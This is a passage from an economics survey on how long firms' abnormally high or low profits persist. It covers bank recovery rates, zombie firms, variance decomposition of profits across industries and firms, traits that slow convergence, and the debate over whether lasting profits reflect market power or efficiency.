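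For all banks together, the expected half-life was between 8 and 13 years, excluding five dates at which he could not detect any adjustment. Among the profitable banks, he detected adjustment only at the first four dates, so from 1988 onwards investors priced their shares almost as if high profits would last for ever. Among the unprofitable banks, the expected speed of adjustment reached 25 per cent a year in June 1986 and 21 per cent in December 1991, which implies half-lives of two and a half to three years. Between those dates, it fell too low to distinguish from zero. Investors expected significantly faster adjustment at unprofitable banks than at profitable ones at eight of the twelve dates.

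The near-zero speed for profitable banks may partly reflect Levonian's assumption that every bank's profits eventually return to its cost of capital. If some banks had a permanent advantage, his model, which has no p̂, could represent it only as extremely slow fading.

The result for unprofitable banks has other weaknesses. Levonian included only banks that had share prices from 1981 to 1991 and whose shares never fell below one dollar, which left 83 of about 150. He also dropped 15 banks that had lost more than half of their shareholders' capital in a year, because his model could imply a negative share price for them. The sample therefore lacks many of the banks in the most trouble. The unprofitable banks also tended to have less capital relative to their assets, and he could not separate the effect of low capital from that of low profits. Limited liability may also have made recovery look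 too fast. Shareholders gain if a weak bank recovers but cannot lose more than their investment if it fails, which raises the share price even when investors expect low profits to continue.

### Recovery, closure or a write-off?

In the samples of Benito, Mueller, and Fama and French, recorded profits rose to normal from below faster than they fell to it from above, and investors expected the same of American banks. Closures and accounting rules can also produce this pattern, so it does not prove that weak businesses improved faster than strong ones declined.

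Closures can remove the firms that would have recovered most slowly, making the average recovery look too fast. Gschwandtner and Hauser cite research on stock returns in which companies that left the stock exchange came disproportionately from the lowest tenth on the measures studied. In Gschwandtner's older American samples, the bottom third of surviving firms closed about half of their initial gap, while the bottom third of firms that exited fell slightly further behind.

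Accounting can make a firm's profits recover even when its business has not improved. Suppose a firm has $100 million of assets and takes in $14 million a year after its running costs. It deducts $10 million for wear on its assets and spends the same amount on replacements, which leaves a profit of $4 million, or 4 per cent. Its accountants then decide that the assets are worth $25 million less than the books show. They deduct this from one year's profit, which becomes a loss of $21 million. The next year, the firm deducts only $7.5 million for wear, so its profit is $6.5 million on assets of $75 million. Its return has gone from 4 per cent to minus 21 and then to almost 9, although it takes in the same amount every year.

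High profits are less likely to follow this pattern, because accountants generally record expected losses early but record gains only once the firm has earned them. Benito mentions that companies may also spread a good result over more years than a bad one. The 49-country study supports this explanation, since low profits recovered faster and high profits faded more slowly where earnings management was common.

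Both distortions push the estimates in the same direction, so the true difference in speed is probably smaller than the recorded one. Researchers could check the effect of write-offs by repeating the analysis with cash flow. To allow for closures, they would need to count how many low-profit firms recover, how many close and how many keep earning low profits.

### Firms that stay unprofitable

Some firms with very low profits neither recover nor close. In unpublished work that Levonian cites, Gup and colleagues sorted banks by return on assets into classes 5 percentage points wide. A bank in the class just above the middle one had a 39 per cent chance of moving into the middle class in the next period, compared with 58 per cent for a bank in the class just below. But the few banks far below the middle class tended to stay there, the opposite of what Fama and French found for firms far from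 the mean. Deposit insurance may partly explain this, because insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money from a failing bank.

Long losing runs also occur on the stock market. InformIT's *Persistent Winning and Losing* reports that about 3 per cent of the 1,000 largest American companies consistently beat their industry's average stock market performance from 1992 to 2002, while about 6 per cent consistently trailed it. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so the companies that trailed for ten years must have repeatedly disappointed investors, not just earned steady low profits.

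Research on "zombie" firms looks more directly at the weakest companies. In *The Walking Dead?* (2017), an OECD working paper, Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot define them as firms at least ten years old whose operating profits have not covered their interest payments for three years in a row. The age limit excludes most start-ups, which often lose money while they grow. The paper found that zombie firms had become more common and tied up more capital since the mid-2000s, and that healthier firms grew more slowly in industries where zombies held a larger share of the capital.

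In *The rise of zombie firms* (2018), Banerjee and Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements studied listed companies in 14 rich countries. They estimated that the chance of a zombie firm still being one a year later rose from about 60 per cent in the late 1980s to about 85 per cent in 2016. If a firm faces the same chance every year, the average time as a zombie rises from two and a half years to nearly seven, not counting the years it takes to qualify. They linked the increase partly to falling interest rates, so firms may have stayed zombies for less time since rates rose in 2022.

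A later paper by Banerjee and Hofmann, *Corporate zombies* (2020), counted firms as zombies only if they also had a low stock market valuation. About a quarter of these eventually disappeared and about 60 per cent stopped being zombies, though many of those relapsed. So even companies that could not pay their interest out of profits recovered more often than they closed. These figures also leave out weak firms with little debt. A firm that earns 3 per cent on its assets and owes nothing is never counted as a zombie, however long its profits stay below the norm.

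### Low profits and the strength of selection

Market selection removes a costly practice by shrinking or closing the firms that use it. High profits that last for decades show that rivals have failed to copy or undercut the leading firms, but not that less profitable firms survive. A drug company can make a 20 per cent profit for thirty years while less efficient drug companies close every year. How long low profits last and how they end are therefore better evidence of how strongly markets select against less profitable firms.

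If a firm reforms and its profits recover quickly, selection has little time to shrink the firm. In the replicator equation, a firm's total loss of market share depends on the sum of its yearly profit shortfalls. If firms reinvest all their profit, a firm that falls 5 points behind the average loses about 10 per cent of its market share if it recovers with a λ of 0.5, and about 22 per cent with a λ of 0.8. Even in the first case, the practice that caused the shortfall may disappear quickly if the firm recovered by abandoning it.

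Estimates of recovery may also be a poor guide to firms that accept lower profits on purpose. Levonian assumes that no firm would intentionally earn less than its cost of capital, and attributes low profits to failed products, misjudged demand and bad luck. Managers try to correct such problems as soon as they can. If a firm inspects every item by hand because its owners want it to, it has no such problem to correct, so its profits could stay below the norm for much longer than the average λ⁻ implies.

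## Which industries and firms keep abnormal profits longest?

Average rates of recovery and decline hide differences between industries and between firms. A firm's profits may be low because it is in a low-profit industry, belongs to a badly run parent company or has problems of its own, and these causes may not last equally long.

### Splitting profit differences into shares

Researchers locate profit differences with variance decomposition, which splits the differences in profit rates into shares due to year, industry, parent company and individual business. Take four invented firms in two industries, with an average return on assets of 9 per cent:

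| Firm | Industry | Return on assets | Industry average minus overall average | Firm minus industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Soft drinks | 16% | +3 | +4 |
| B | Soft drinks | 8% | +3 | −4 |
| C | Paper | 10% | −3 | +4 |
| D | Paper | 2% | −3 | −4 |

The squares of the four industry gaps add up to 36, and the squares of the four firm gaps add up to 64. The total is 100, so industry accounts for 36 per cent of the variation, and differences between firms in the same industry account for the other 64 per cent.

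Large companies often own businesses in several industries, so researchers usually treat each business as a separate unit and ask how much its parent matters. In this example, A and C beat their industries' averages by 4 points, while B and D fall below theirs. If one parent owns A and C and another owns B and D, the whole 64 per cent belongs to the parents. If one parent owns A and D and the other owns B and C, each has one business above its industry's average and one below, so the parents' share is zero and the 64 per cent belongs to the individual businesses.

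Vanneste (2017), in *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?*, uses similar sets of four businesses and warns that a pattern from a single year may be purely random. If A and B swapped profit rates the next year, and C and D did the same, the gaps between firms were only luck. A one-year study would report 36 and 64 per cent whether or not the rates later swapped.

### Why Schmalensee and Rumelt disagreed

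The best-known dispute in this literature concerns that problem. In the traditional view, as Misangyi, Elms and colleagues (2006) describe it, a firm is a single business whose results depend on the structure of its industry, such as concentration and barriers to entry, so profits should differ mainly between industries. Schmalensee's *Do markets differ much?* (a 1984 working paper, published as a journal article in 1985) seemed to confirm this. It found that industry had the strongest effect on profits, while the parent company and the business's market share hardly mattered.

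Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. He used large companies' reports to the US Federal Trade Commission on each of their lines of business. Parent companies again had a negligible effect, but the stable effect of industry was small and that of the individual business was very large. According to Wang and Coff (2022), in *On the Matter of How Much Industry Matters*, this result shook the field of business strategy.

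The two results conflict less than they seem. Schmalensee had only one year of data, so he could not tell a business's lasting advantages from its luck that year. He used market share to represent differences between businesses in the same industry, so any advantage unrelated to market share was left unexplained. So industry could be the strongest effect he identified even if most lasting differences were between individual businesses.

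Rumelt had several years of data, so he could separate stable effects from fluctuating ones. This raised the share of profit variation attributed to individual businesses, because some of what had looked like luck recurred every year. It also lowered the share attributed to industry. If paper makers all have a good year because pulp is cheap, a one-year study counts their high profits as an industry effect, but Rumelt could count them as a fluctuation.

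*How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?* (McGahan and Porter, 1997) attributes 32 per cent of the variation in profitability in American public corporations to the individual business, 19 per cent to industry, 4 per cent to the parent company and 2 per cent to the year. The other 43 per cent is unexplained. The table compares these results with Vanneste's later meta-analysis of 18 samples from 16 studies.

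| Study | Data | Industry | Parent | Individual business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmalensee | American businesses, one year | Strongest effect | Very weak | Not separable from luck |
| Rumelt | American businesses, several years | Small stable effect | Negligible | Very large stable effect |
| McGahan and Porter | American public corporations | 19% | 4% | 32% |
| Vanneste | 18 samples, about 225,000 observations | 8% | 14% | 36% |

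Rumelt's results may differ from McGahan and Porter's partly because the two studies covered different industries. Rumelt's data came from a Federal Trade Commission survey of mainly manufacturers, and McGahan and Porter found that industry mattered less in manufacturing than in services, retail and wholesale trade, or hotels and entertainment.

*Do Firms Differ Much?* (1991) found the same ranking in an industry where all the firms sell similar products. It examined Texas companies that each owned several banks in different local markets. Differences between companies mattered more than differences between markets, although the size of both effects changed over time.

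### Too few firms in each industry

Even a study with many years of data can overstate the importance of industry. Suppose profits depend on luck alone and each industry in the sample has two firms. Some industries will happen to contain two lucky firms and others two unlucky ones, so the industry averages will differ. A simple decomposition would attribute about half of the variation in profits to industry, or about a tenth if each industry had ten firms.

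Vanneste simulated businesses whose profits depended equally on industry and the business itself. With two businesses per industry, the simple method attributed 51 per cent of the variation to industry and 19 per cent to the business. With 167 per industry, the figures were 33 and 38 per cent. In 25 real samples from nine studies, he predicted the published shares well using only the number of industries, businesses and other groups in each sample.

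More advanced methods try to correct for this, but they also perform poorly with fewer than about five firms per group. A meta-regression of 119 published estimates found that samples with fewer than five firms per industry put industry's share of the variation about 6.5 percentage points higher than samples with more than ten. This is a large difference, since the average estimate was only 8.9 per cent. Early studies had left the impression that the share was about 20 per cent, but the researchers concluded that the true average is probably below 8.9 per cent.

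They then tested the explanation on the accounts of French, Italian and Spanish firms for 2003 to 2011. In the full set of about 125,000 Italian firms, with 201 firms per narrowly defined industry, industry explained 2.3 per cent of the variation. In a random sample of 1 per cent of these firms, with four per industry, the estimate rose to 19.8 per cent. In France, it rose from 1.8 per cent with 595 firms per industry to 5.1 per cent with about ten.

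Industry may still matter among large companies, despite its very low shares in the full samples. Samples of this size consist mostly of small firms, whose profits probably vary more from year to year. That variation counts as a difference between firms in this analysis, which makes industry's share look smaller.

Measuring by variance also exaggerates the contrast between industry and firm. Variance squares differences, so an effect twice as large counts four times as much. In Vanneste's meta-analysis, the individual business accounts for more than four times as much of the variance in profits as industry does, but its typical effect is only about twice as large. The parent company matters somewhat more than industry on either measure, contrary to the early American results.

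### Large differences and lasting differences

Variance decomposition mainly measures how large profit differences are. A small difference between industries could last for decades while larger differences between firms disappear within a few years. McGahan and Porter studied duration in *The persistence of shocks to profitability* (1999). According to Bou and Satorra, they concluded that industry effects last longer than firm effects, and Jacobson and Hansen later reached the same conclusion.

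Bou and Satorra measured both the size and the duration of abnormal profits, using the returns on assets of large Spanish firms from 1995 to 2000. They excluded firms that operated in more than one industry to leave out the effect of parent companies. They then split the variation in returns between industries, and between firms in the same industry, each into a permanent part and a part that fades. The last column below follows from their estimates.

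| Source of difference | Permanent variance | Temporary variance | Share that is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between industries | 3.2 | 4.1 | 44% |
| Between firms in the same industry | 13.9 | 50.5 | 22% |

A firm's permanent advantage or handicap within its industry is typically about 3.7 percentage points, and an industry's is about 1.8 (the square roots of these variances).

Temporary differences faded at the same rate at both levels, with a λ of 0.744 and a half-life of about 2.3 years. They faded more slowly than in most studies, partly because the model separates out the one-year shocks that lower λ in an ordinary AR(1) model.

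Bou and Satorra concluded in the version published in 2007 that industries and firms do not differ significantly in their rates of convergence. This seems to contradict McGahan and Porter, but those rates describe only the temporary parts of profit differences, and the permanent parts also matter. In the Spanish estimates, leaving aside shocks that last only one year, an industry's position has a correlation of about .57 with its position five years later. For a firm's position within its industry, the correlation is about .39. A typical industry difference therefore lasts longer, even though the temporary parts fade equally fast. But differences between firms start out so much larger that they still make up 81 per cent of the permanent variance.

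Six years of data are too few to distinguish a permanent gap from one that shrinks by, say, 3 per cent a year. The estimate of equal fading rates is also uncertain, because the temporary differences between industries are small, which makes their λ hard to measure.

Longer studies also find that most lasting differences in profit are within industries. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner report that in Mueller's 1986 book, a firm's industries explained about 30 per cent of the variation in long-run projected profits. The figure was below 26 per cent in the studies by Yurtoglu and Gschwandtner. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner say that industry explained almost 50 per cent of the variation in profits among the American companies they studied, but their model also includes the previous year's profit, which alone explains 44 per cent.

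Most lasting profit gaps are between firms that face roughly the same customers, suppliers and laws, so a firm can apparently stay less profitable than its direct rivals for years. Barriers that protect a whole industry cannot explain why some of its firms earn much more than others.

### Which industry traits slow convergence?

If entry erodes abnormal profits, those profits should last longer where entry is difficult or where a few firms can avoid competing hard. Researchers have tested this by relating λ and p̂ to measurable traits of industries. A trait can affect λ without affecting p̂, or the reverse, so studies that seem to disagree may be measuring different things.

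Waring (1996) compared how long firms' profits persist in different industries. *Information Transparency and Profitability Convergence* (2018) cites this work for the view that profits converge faster in industries that have many firms or use a lot of capital. It also notes the argument that highly skilled work slows convergence, because outsiders find complex methods hard to understand and copy.

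The effect of capital is the more surprising, because Marshall's theory implies that durable plant should slow convergence. Stigler's data agree with Waring's view, but too weakly to be reliable. A possible reason for the effect is that rivals can buy the same machines but not another firm's experience. The effect may also depend on how specialised the plant is.

Concentration has the most consistent effect on how slowly abnormal profits fade. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner measured concentration as the percentage of an industry's output that its four largest firms produce. Among 156 American companies from 1950 to 1999, each additional percentage point added about 0.005 to λ. λ is therefore about 0.2 higher when the four largest firms produce 60 per cent of output than when they produce 20 per cent. An increase in λ from 0.5 to 0.7 would nearly double the half-life of abnormal profits,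 from one year to 1.9 years.

Yurtoglu found the same sign in Turkey, as did Kambhampati in India, though the Indian evidence is weaker. Gschwandtner found a small positive effect in the United States, and Stigler's profit rankings lasted longer in concentrated industries. Gschwandtner's sample overlaps with the 156 companies, so these results are not all independent, but they cover three countries and several methods.

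Studies of the level of profits give less consistent results. Salinger (1990) recounts the influential finding that when a regression includes both market share and concentration, market share has a positive effect on profitability and concentration has a small negative one. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner list similar results by Ravenscraft, Martin and Maruyama, as well as a negative effect of concentration in Mueller's American data. Firms in a concentrated industry may keep prices low to discourage newcomers, or spend their profits on competing through advertising and new products. These results are compatible with the finding on λ, because modest profits can also fade slowly.

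Profits tend to persist less in industries with more firms, just as they do in less concentrated industries, but the effect is small. Kessides found this pattern in American industries, but Gschwandtner found no significant relationship. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found that an additional thousand firms lowered λ by only about 0.01. They interpret the results for concentration and industry size as support for a theory associated with Edward Chamberlin, in which a few firms recognise that a price war would hurt them all and so avoid one.

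Industry growth could either shorten or prolong abnormal profits. In a fast-growing industry, established firms may struggle to keep newcomers out, which is one reason Glen and colleagues gave for the low λ in developing countries. But strong demand also lets firms sell more without cutting prices. Studies by Kessides and Gschwandtner for the United States and by Kambhampati for India found larger or more persistent profits in growing industries, which favours the second effect. Industry growth was not a significant predictor in Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner's model, which measured growth in the number of firms rather than in sales.

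Research and advertising should also slow convergence, since patents and loyal customers are hard to take from a firm. *Information Transparency and Profitability Convergence* cites work by Roberts and by Bunch and Smiley for this effect. But leaving research and brands off the balance sheet inflates returns on assets, so a positive relationship between research spending and long-run profit is weak evidence that research protects a firm from competition.

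### Do visible profits converge faster?

Rivals can respond only to what they know, so *Information Transparency and Profitability Convergence* tests whether profits fade faster in industries where outsiders can see firms' prospects more clearly. It measures transparency by how well share prices predict future profits. For each industry and year, it relates share returns to past, current and future earnings. If shares rise this year at firms whose profits will rise later, investors must already have some information about those profits.

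In American data from 1980 to 2012, more transparent industries had less persistent profits the following year. Nearly all the effect came from firms with abnormally low profits, which recovered faster. High profits did not fade significantly faster. Transparency may help weak firms learn better methods from their rivals, or help shareholders put pressure on their managers.

Transparency also made entry and exit more responsive. More businesses entered industries whose profits were about to improve, especially where share prices anticipated profits better. But entry did not noticeably erode the leading firms' profits, so knowing that a rival is successful may not be enough to compete with it.

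Profit per dollar of sales persisted less in more transparent industries, but there was less evidence that sales per dollar of assets did. Information may therefore even out prices and costs more than it spreads efficient ways of using plant and equipment. The measure of transparency is indirect, though, because investors may anticipate profits from information that wouldn't help rivals improve. The relationship could also reflect some other difference between industries.

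### Which firm traits predict lasting profits?

Researchers have studied market share more than any other firm trait, and its effects conflict. Mueller noticed in 1977 that many persistently profitable companies dominated their markets. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner cite several studies, beginning with Shepherd in 1972, in which firms with larger market shares were more profitable, though economists dispute whether this reflects market power or efficiency. In their own data, temporary gains lasted longer at firms with larger market shares (a higher λ), but those firms' profits eventually settled at a lower level.

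Their measure of market share may explain this. They divided each company's total sales by the sales of its main industry, so a company that made both tyres and golf balls could appear to dominate the tyre market. The average company in the sample had a market share of 62 per cent, while the four largest firms together produced only 42 per cent of the average industry's output. These averages are hard to reconcile unless many companies sold much of their output in other industries. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner acknowledge that their measure partly captures diversification. Many other studies have found lower profits at diversified companies, and a shock may take longer to fade when a company operates in many markets.

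The estimated effect of a firm's own growth on how long its profits persist depends on the method. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found a lower λ at companies with faster sales growth when they used the direct method, which their simulations favoured, but a higher λ when they used the older two-step method. They interpret the lower λ as slow adjustment at growing firms, but it means that temporary profits fade faster. With both methods, fast-growing companies had higher long-run profits. This may be partly because profitable companies have more money to invest in growth.

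A firm's size is a poor predictor of lasting profits. Yurtoglu and Gschwandtner found no significant effect, while Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found slightly higher long-run profits at larger companies in one version of their model. Size is a much better predictor of whether a company remains independent. According to Mueller's 1983 report, 84 per cent of the 200 largest American companies of 1950 still existed in 1972, compared with 46 per cent of those ranked from 501st to 1,000th.

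The American evidence mostly links risk to lower profits, the opposite of what we would expect if lasting profits compensated investors for unpredictable results. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found that companies with more volatile profits had both a lower λ and lower long-run profits. Gschwandtner found a small negative effect, and Mueller's 1986 book found lower long-run profits at companies whose returns moved more closely with those of other firms. Mueller suggested that weak companies take risks to improve their results, so low profits may cause risk. In Turkey, however, Yurtoglu found that the most profitable firms also had the most variable profits.

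Volatility is also a flawed predictor of λ. One-year accounting errors make profits more volatile and lower the estimated λ, so the two would be related even if risk had no effect on competition.

A few other traits have appeared in only one or two studies. Yurtoglu found that Turkish firms that exported more of their output had lower long-run profits, perhaps because they faced stronger competition abroad, and that firms in a business group had higher profits. Khanna and Rivkin also found that group membership raised profitability in emerging markets. Groups can share money and managers among members, but they can also move profits between them, so a member's accounts may not show how well its own business performs.

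In the table below, "more robust" means that several studies found the same direction, even if the effect was small.

| Predictor | How slowly temporary profits fade (λ) | Long-run profit level | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *More robust* | | | |
| High industry concentration | Slower in the United States, Turkey and India | Signs conflict | Some samples overlap |
| Many firms in the industry | Faster or no clear effect | Lower in one American study | Very small effect |
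| Industry growth | Usually slower | Usually higher | Depends on how researchers measure growth |
| *Unstable* | | | |
| Large market share | Slower in one American study | Signs conflict | Confused with diversification |
| Fast growth of the firm | Sign depends on the method | Higher | Profits may cause growth |
| Large firm | No consistent effect | None or slightly higher | Large firms are less likely to disappear |
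| Volatile or risky profits | Faster in one American study | Lower in the United States, higher in Turkey | Low profits may cause risk |
| *Too little reliable evidence* | | | |
| Heavy use of capital | Probably faster | Unclear | Conflicts with Marshall's theory |
| Research and advertising | Probably slower | Probably higher | Missing assets inflate returns |
| Transparent industry | Faster, mainly for low profits | Unclear | Indirect measure |

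## Do profits last because of market power or efficiency?

Firms tend to be more profitable when they have large market shares or operate in concentrated industries. Capon, Farley and Hoenig (1990), in *Determinants of Financial Performance*, reviewed 320 studies and counted 779 results in which profitability rose with industry concentration and 353 in which it fell. Economists disagree about why, and their rival explanations also apply to profits that last.

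### Market power and efficiency as causes

Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost without losing the business to rivals. In 1951 the economist Joe Bain published an influential test of its link with concentration. In a concentrated industry, where four firms might make most of the output, each firm knows that the others would match a price cut, so none gains much from cutting, and prices can stay high even if the firms never discuss them. High profits should attract newcomers, but patents, licences or the expense of building a well-known brand may keep them out, and the profits then last as long as the barrier does.

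A dominant firm can also keep prices high by itself if its competitors are too small to replace it. This could explain why many of the persistently profitable companies in Mueller's 1977 study dominated their markets.

*Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (Demsetz 1973) argues that concentration is a result of firms' success rather than the cause of it. A firm that finds a cheaper way to produce, or makes a better product, earns high profits and grows at its rivals' expense, which concentrates the industry. *The Gains and Losses from Industrial Concentration* (Peltzman 1977) illustrates this with an industry of many equally efficient firms, one of which discovers a cheaper method. That firm can expand a great deal while barely lowering the market price, so it keeps nearly all of the saving as profit.

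These profits last only if rivals cannot copy the method. Management scholars developed this point into the resource-based view of the firm, which they associate mainly with Jay Barney's 1991 article *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage*. Barney argued that a resource gives a lasting advantage if it is valuable, rare and hard to imitate, and has no close substitute. Rivals may fail to imitate a firm because its methods grew out of an unusual history, or because even its own managers don't know exactly why it does well. The firm must also have obtained the resource for less than it is worth. If its success depends on one engineer whom any rival would hire, she can demand most of the extra profit as salary.

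A firm might also stay ahead by finding new advantages as fast as the old ones erode. Eklund and Wiberg (2007) tested this in an earlier version of Wiberg's 2009 paper, using data on 293 large European firms from 1984 to 2004. In their estimates, a firm that spent 4 per cent of its sales on research earned about 1 percentage point more on its assets the next year than if it had spent nothing. They conclude that profits can persist without significant barriers to entry, but research also produces patents, which are barriers to entry. In addition, only four of the firms reported any research spending in 1984, compared with 81 in 2004, and they apparently counted the others as spending nothing. Some of the measured increases in research may therefore be changes in reporting.

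### Demsetz's test

Demsetz got the idea for a test from a remark he heard at the University of Chicago that General Motors was the only car company making money (Essential Scholars, *Essential UCLA School of Economics*, 2023). If collusion were keeping car prices high, the smaller carmakers should have profited too. An invented industry, in which costs include a normal profit, illustrates the reasoning.

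| Situation | Price | Large firms' unit cost | Small firms' unit cost | Large firms' abnormal profit | Small firms' abnormal profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion, equal costs | $12 | $10 | $10 | $2 | $2 |
| Competition, large firms more efficient | $10 | $8 | $10 | $2 | $0 |
| Collusion, large firms more efficient | $12 | $10 | $12 | $2 | $0 |

Demsetz compared large and small firms in 95 American industry groups in 1963. In unconcentrated industries, they earned similar returns. In highly concentrated ones, the large firms earned more. *A Review of the Economic Basis for Broad-Based Horizontal Merger Policy* (Pautler, 1982) reports that this gap did not shrink as concentration rose. Demsetz inferred that the large firms had lower costs. Carter later found a similar result in more than 600 narrower industries. The profit margins of an industry's four largest firms rose with concentration,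 but those of the fifth to eighth largest did not detectably rise.

However, the same pattern appears if large firms have lower costs and also collude, as in the last row of the table. They could supply the whole market at $10, but they hold back output to keep the price at $12, which lets inefficient small firms survive. Leonard Weiss raised a version of this objection, known as umbrella pricing, in 1974. Peltzman, whose results mostly support the efficiency explanation, agreed that Demsetz's data could not rule out collusion. The test is therefore good evidence against collusion among equally efficient firms, but much weaker evidence against collusion in general.

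Michael Porter objected that small firms would copy the successful ones if nothing stopped them. He also found that the leading firms were not the most profitable in many industries, though his data covered only 38 broadly defined groups of consumer goods. Pautler thinks that Demsetz would have accepted such cases as temporary, since unprofitable leaders should shrink over time.

Bond and Greenberg reanalysed Demsetz's data and found that concentration no longer had a significant effect on profits once they controlled for advertising. This could mean that strong brands keep newcomers out, but firms may also advertise profitable products more heavily.

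Luck could also make profits and market share rise together, without any market power or economies of scale. Richard Mancke used a simulation to show that lucky firms earn more and therefore grow faster. If luck were the main cause, the relationship should be strongest in unpredictable markets, but Caves, Gale and Porter found that it generally was not.

### What prices and costs add

Profit is the difference between price and cost, so profit data cannot show whether a firm's high profit comes from a high price or a low cost. More years of data do not help, because a firm that earns $2 a unit above normal for thirty years has the same λ and p̂ in either case.

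Peltzman therefore estimated the effects on prices and costs separately, for 165 American manufacturing industries between 1947 and 1967. In the average industry that became more concentrated, the four largest firms' combined market share rose by 8.8 percentage points. Unit costs fell by about 8 per cent compared with an industry whose concentration did not change, while prices fell by only about 5.6 per cent, so profits rose.

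These numbers give some support to both explanations. Lower costs alone would have reduced prices by about 7.5 per cent, but higher concentration raised prices by 1.9 per cent at any given level of costs, and Peltzman thought collusion was the more plausible reason for this increase. The increase accounts for about four fifths of the 2.4-point widening between price and cost. In another version, Peltzman let firms keep more of the savings that came with concentration than of other savings, which reduced that proportion to about two fifths. In both versions, buyers paid less overall, even though firms probably used some market power. *The Price Effects of Rising Concentration in US Food Manufacturing* applied a similar method, also found both effects, and concluded that efficiency was the stronger.

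The period studied can change the answer. Between 1958 and 1967, each extra point of concentration came with costs only 0.03 per cent lower, but with prices almost 0.3 per cent higher at given costs. Someone with only those nine years of data would have seen mostly market power. Peltzman's explanation is that cost savings take two decades or more to appear in full. The economist F. M. Scherer questioned what had caused the savings. In his reading of the industries' histories, new products made some firms grow quickly, and that growth lowered their costs.

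Studies that compare prices across local markets support the market-power explanation more clearly. Pautler describes research by Heggestad and Mingo on 332 banks in 69 American metropolitan areas. Banks charged more for loans and accounts in concentrated markets, but a bank's own market share made no detectable difference to its prices. If large banks had charged more because they offered better service, their own share should have mattered. But governments restricted entry into banking at the time, so the result may not apply to industries that anyone can enter.

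A merger raises concentration even if neither firm has become more efficient. Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce compared American factories that were acquired in mergers with similar factories, and with factories whose announced merger was not yet complete. Equitable Growth's *New research on market power and productivity* reports that prices rose relative to costs after a merger, but that the factories did not become significantly more productive. This is evidence of market power in firms that grow by acquisition, but it doesn't show whether firms that grow by winning customers profit from market power or efficiency.

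Productivity figures can also hide market power. Researchers often know a factory's revenue but not how many goods it makes. If the factory raises its price by 10 per cent and sells the same number of goods, it looks 10 per cent more productive.

### Markups and superstar firms

The recent dispute concerns markups, the ratio of a firm's price to its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Marginal cost does not appear in a firm's accounts. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, inferred the markup from inputs that a firm can adjust quickly, such as materials:

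$$\text{markup} = \frac{\theta}{s}$$

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of the input, and *s* is the input's cost as a share of revenue. If θ is 0.85 and the input costs 70 per cent of revenue, the markup is 1.21, so the price is 21 per cent above marginal cost. If the input's share falls to 53 per cent and θ stays the same, the markup rises to 1.60.

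"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" estimates that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. The median markup hardly changed. The increase came from firms whose markups were already high, and from the growth of such firms relative to others. Average profit rose much less, from about 1 to 8 per cent of sales, because overheads rose as well. A markup has to pay for research, software and head offices, so a firm with a high markup may earn only normal profits.

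In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation based on efficiency. They argue that globalisation and new technology have shifted sales towards the most productive firms in each industry. These "superstar firms" have high markups, so the average markup can rise even if no firm raises its own. For example, if one firm has a markup of 1.1 and another 1.6, and the second firm's share of sales grows from 50 to 80 per cent, the average rises from 1.35 to 1.5. Autor and colleagues also found that productivity tended to grow faster in industries that became more concentrated. In *Productivity, Prices, and Concentration in Manufacturing*, Peltzman (2022) similarly attributes wider margins between 1982 and 2012 mainly to productivity gains.

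Researchers disagree about how much concentration has risen. Gustavo Grullon and colleagues, whose work is described in ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020), used data on listed companies and broadly defined industries, and found that concentration had increased in more than 75 per cent of American industries since the late 1990s. ITIF's *Corporate Concentration Is Good for Productivity and Wages* (2024) uses census data and narrower industries, and puts the average share of the four largest firms at 34.3 per cent in 2002 and 35.3 per cent in 2017. ITIF is a think tank with a stake in the argument, but the different data probably explain much of the disagreement.

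The markup estimates have serious critics. James Traina, in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018), counted marketing and management among the adjustable inputs, since firms spend more and more on them, and found only a modest rise in markups. Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and Zoch raised a more basic problem in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (2021). Researchers who have only revenue data estimate how much revenue, instead of output, rises with the input. A firm that maximises profit buys more of an input until the last dollar spent on it brings in one dollar of revenue. A 1% rise in the input then always raises revenue by *s* percent, so the formula gives a markup of 1 whatever the true markup is.

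Döpper, MacKay, Miller and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* by using both prices and quantities for consumer goods in more than 100 categories. They estimated how strongly American buyers respond to prices, then inferred marginal costs by assuming that firms set the most profitable prices. Markups rose by about 30 per cent between 2006 and 2019, mostly because marginal costs fell while prices, adjusted for inflation, changed little. Buyers had also become less sensitive to price. If this is right, competition did not force firms to pass on the savings from lower costs. The inferred costs would be wrong if firms set prices in some other way.

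Most lasting profit gaps are between firms in the same industry, so they more likely come from individual firms' advantages than from industry-wide collusion. Some of these advantages, such as cheaper production, clearly reflect efficiency. A popular brand or a patented drug is harder to classify, since the product may be better and the firm may be the only one able to sell it.

### How much extra cost can each kind of firm bear?

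Two firms that earn the same abnormal profit for different reasons can differ in how much extra cost they can bear. Suppose one firm has costs of $10 a unit and a patent that lets it charge $12, while another has costs of $8 and charges $10, which is what its rivals' products cost to make. If both start inspecting every item by hand and this adds $1 a unit, each firm still earns $1 above normal and keeps its customers.

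If inspection adds $3, the efficient firm's costs rise to $11. It cannot charge more than $10 without losing customers to its rivals, so it must stop inspecting, accept below-normal profits or shrink. It can spend up to $2 on inspection, the size of its cost advantage, and still earn a normal profit. The patent holder's costs rise to $13, but it can raise its price because its customers have no other supplier. Whether it still earns a normal profit depends on how much less they buy.

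Most barriers protect a firm less completely than this. If newcomers could get around the patent and supply a similar product for $13.50, the firm would start to lose customers once it charged more than that.

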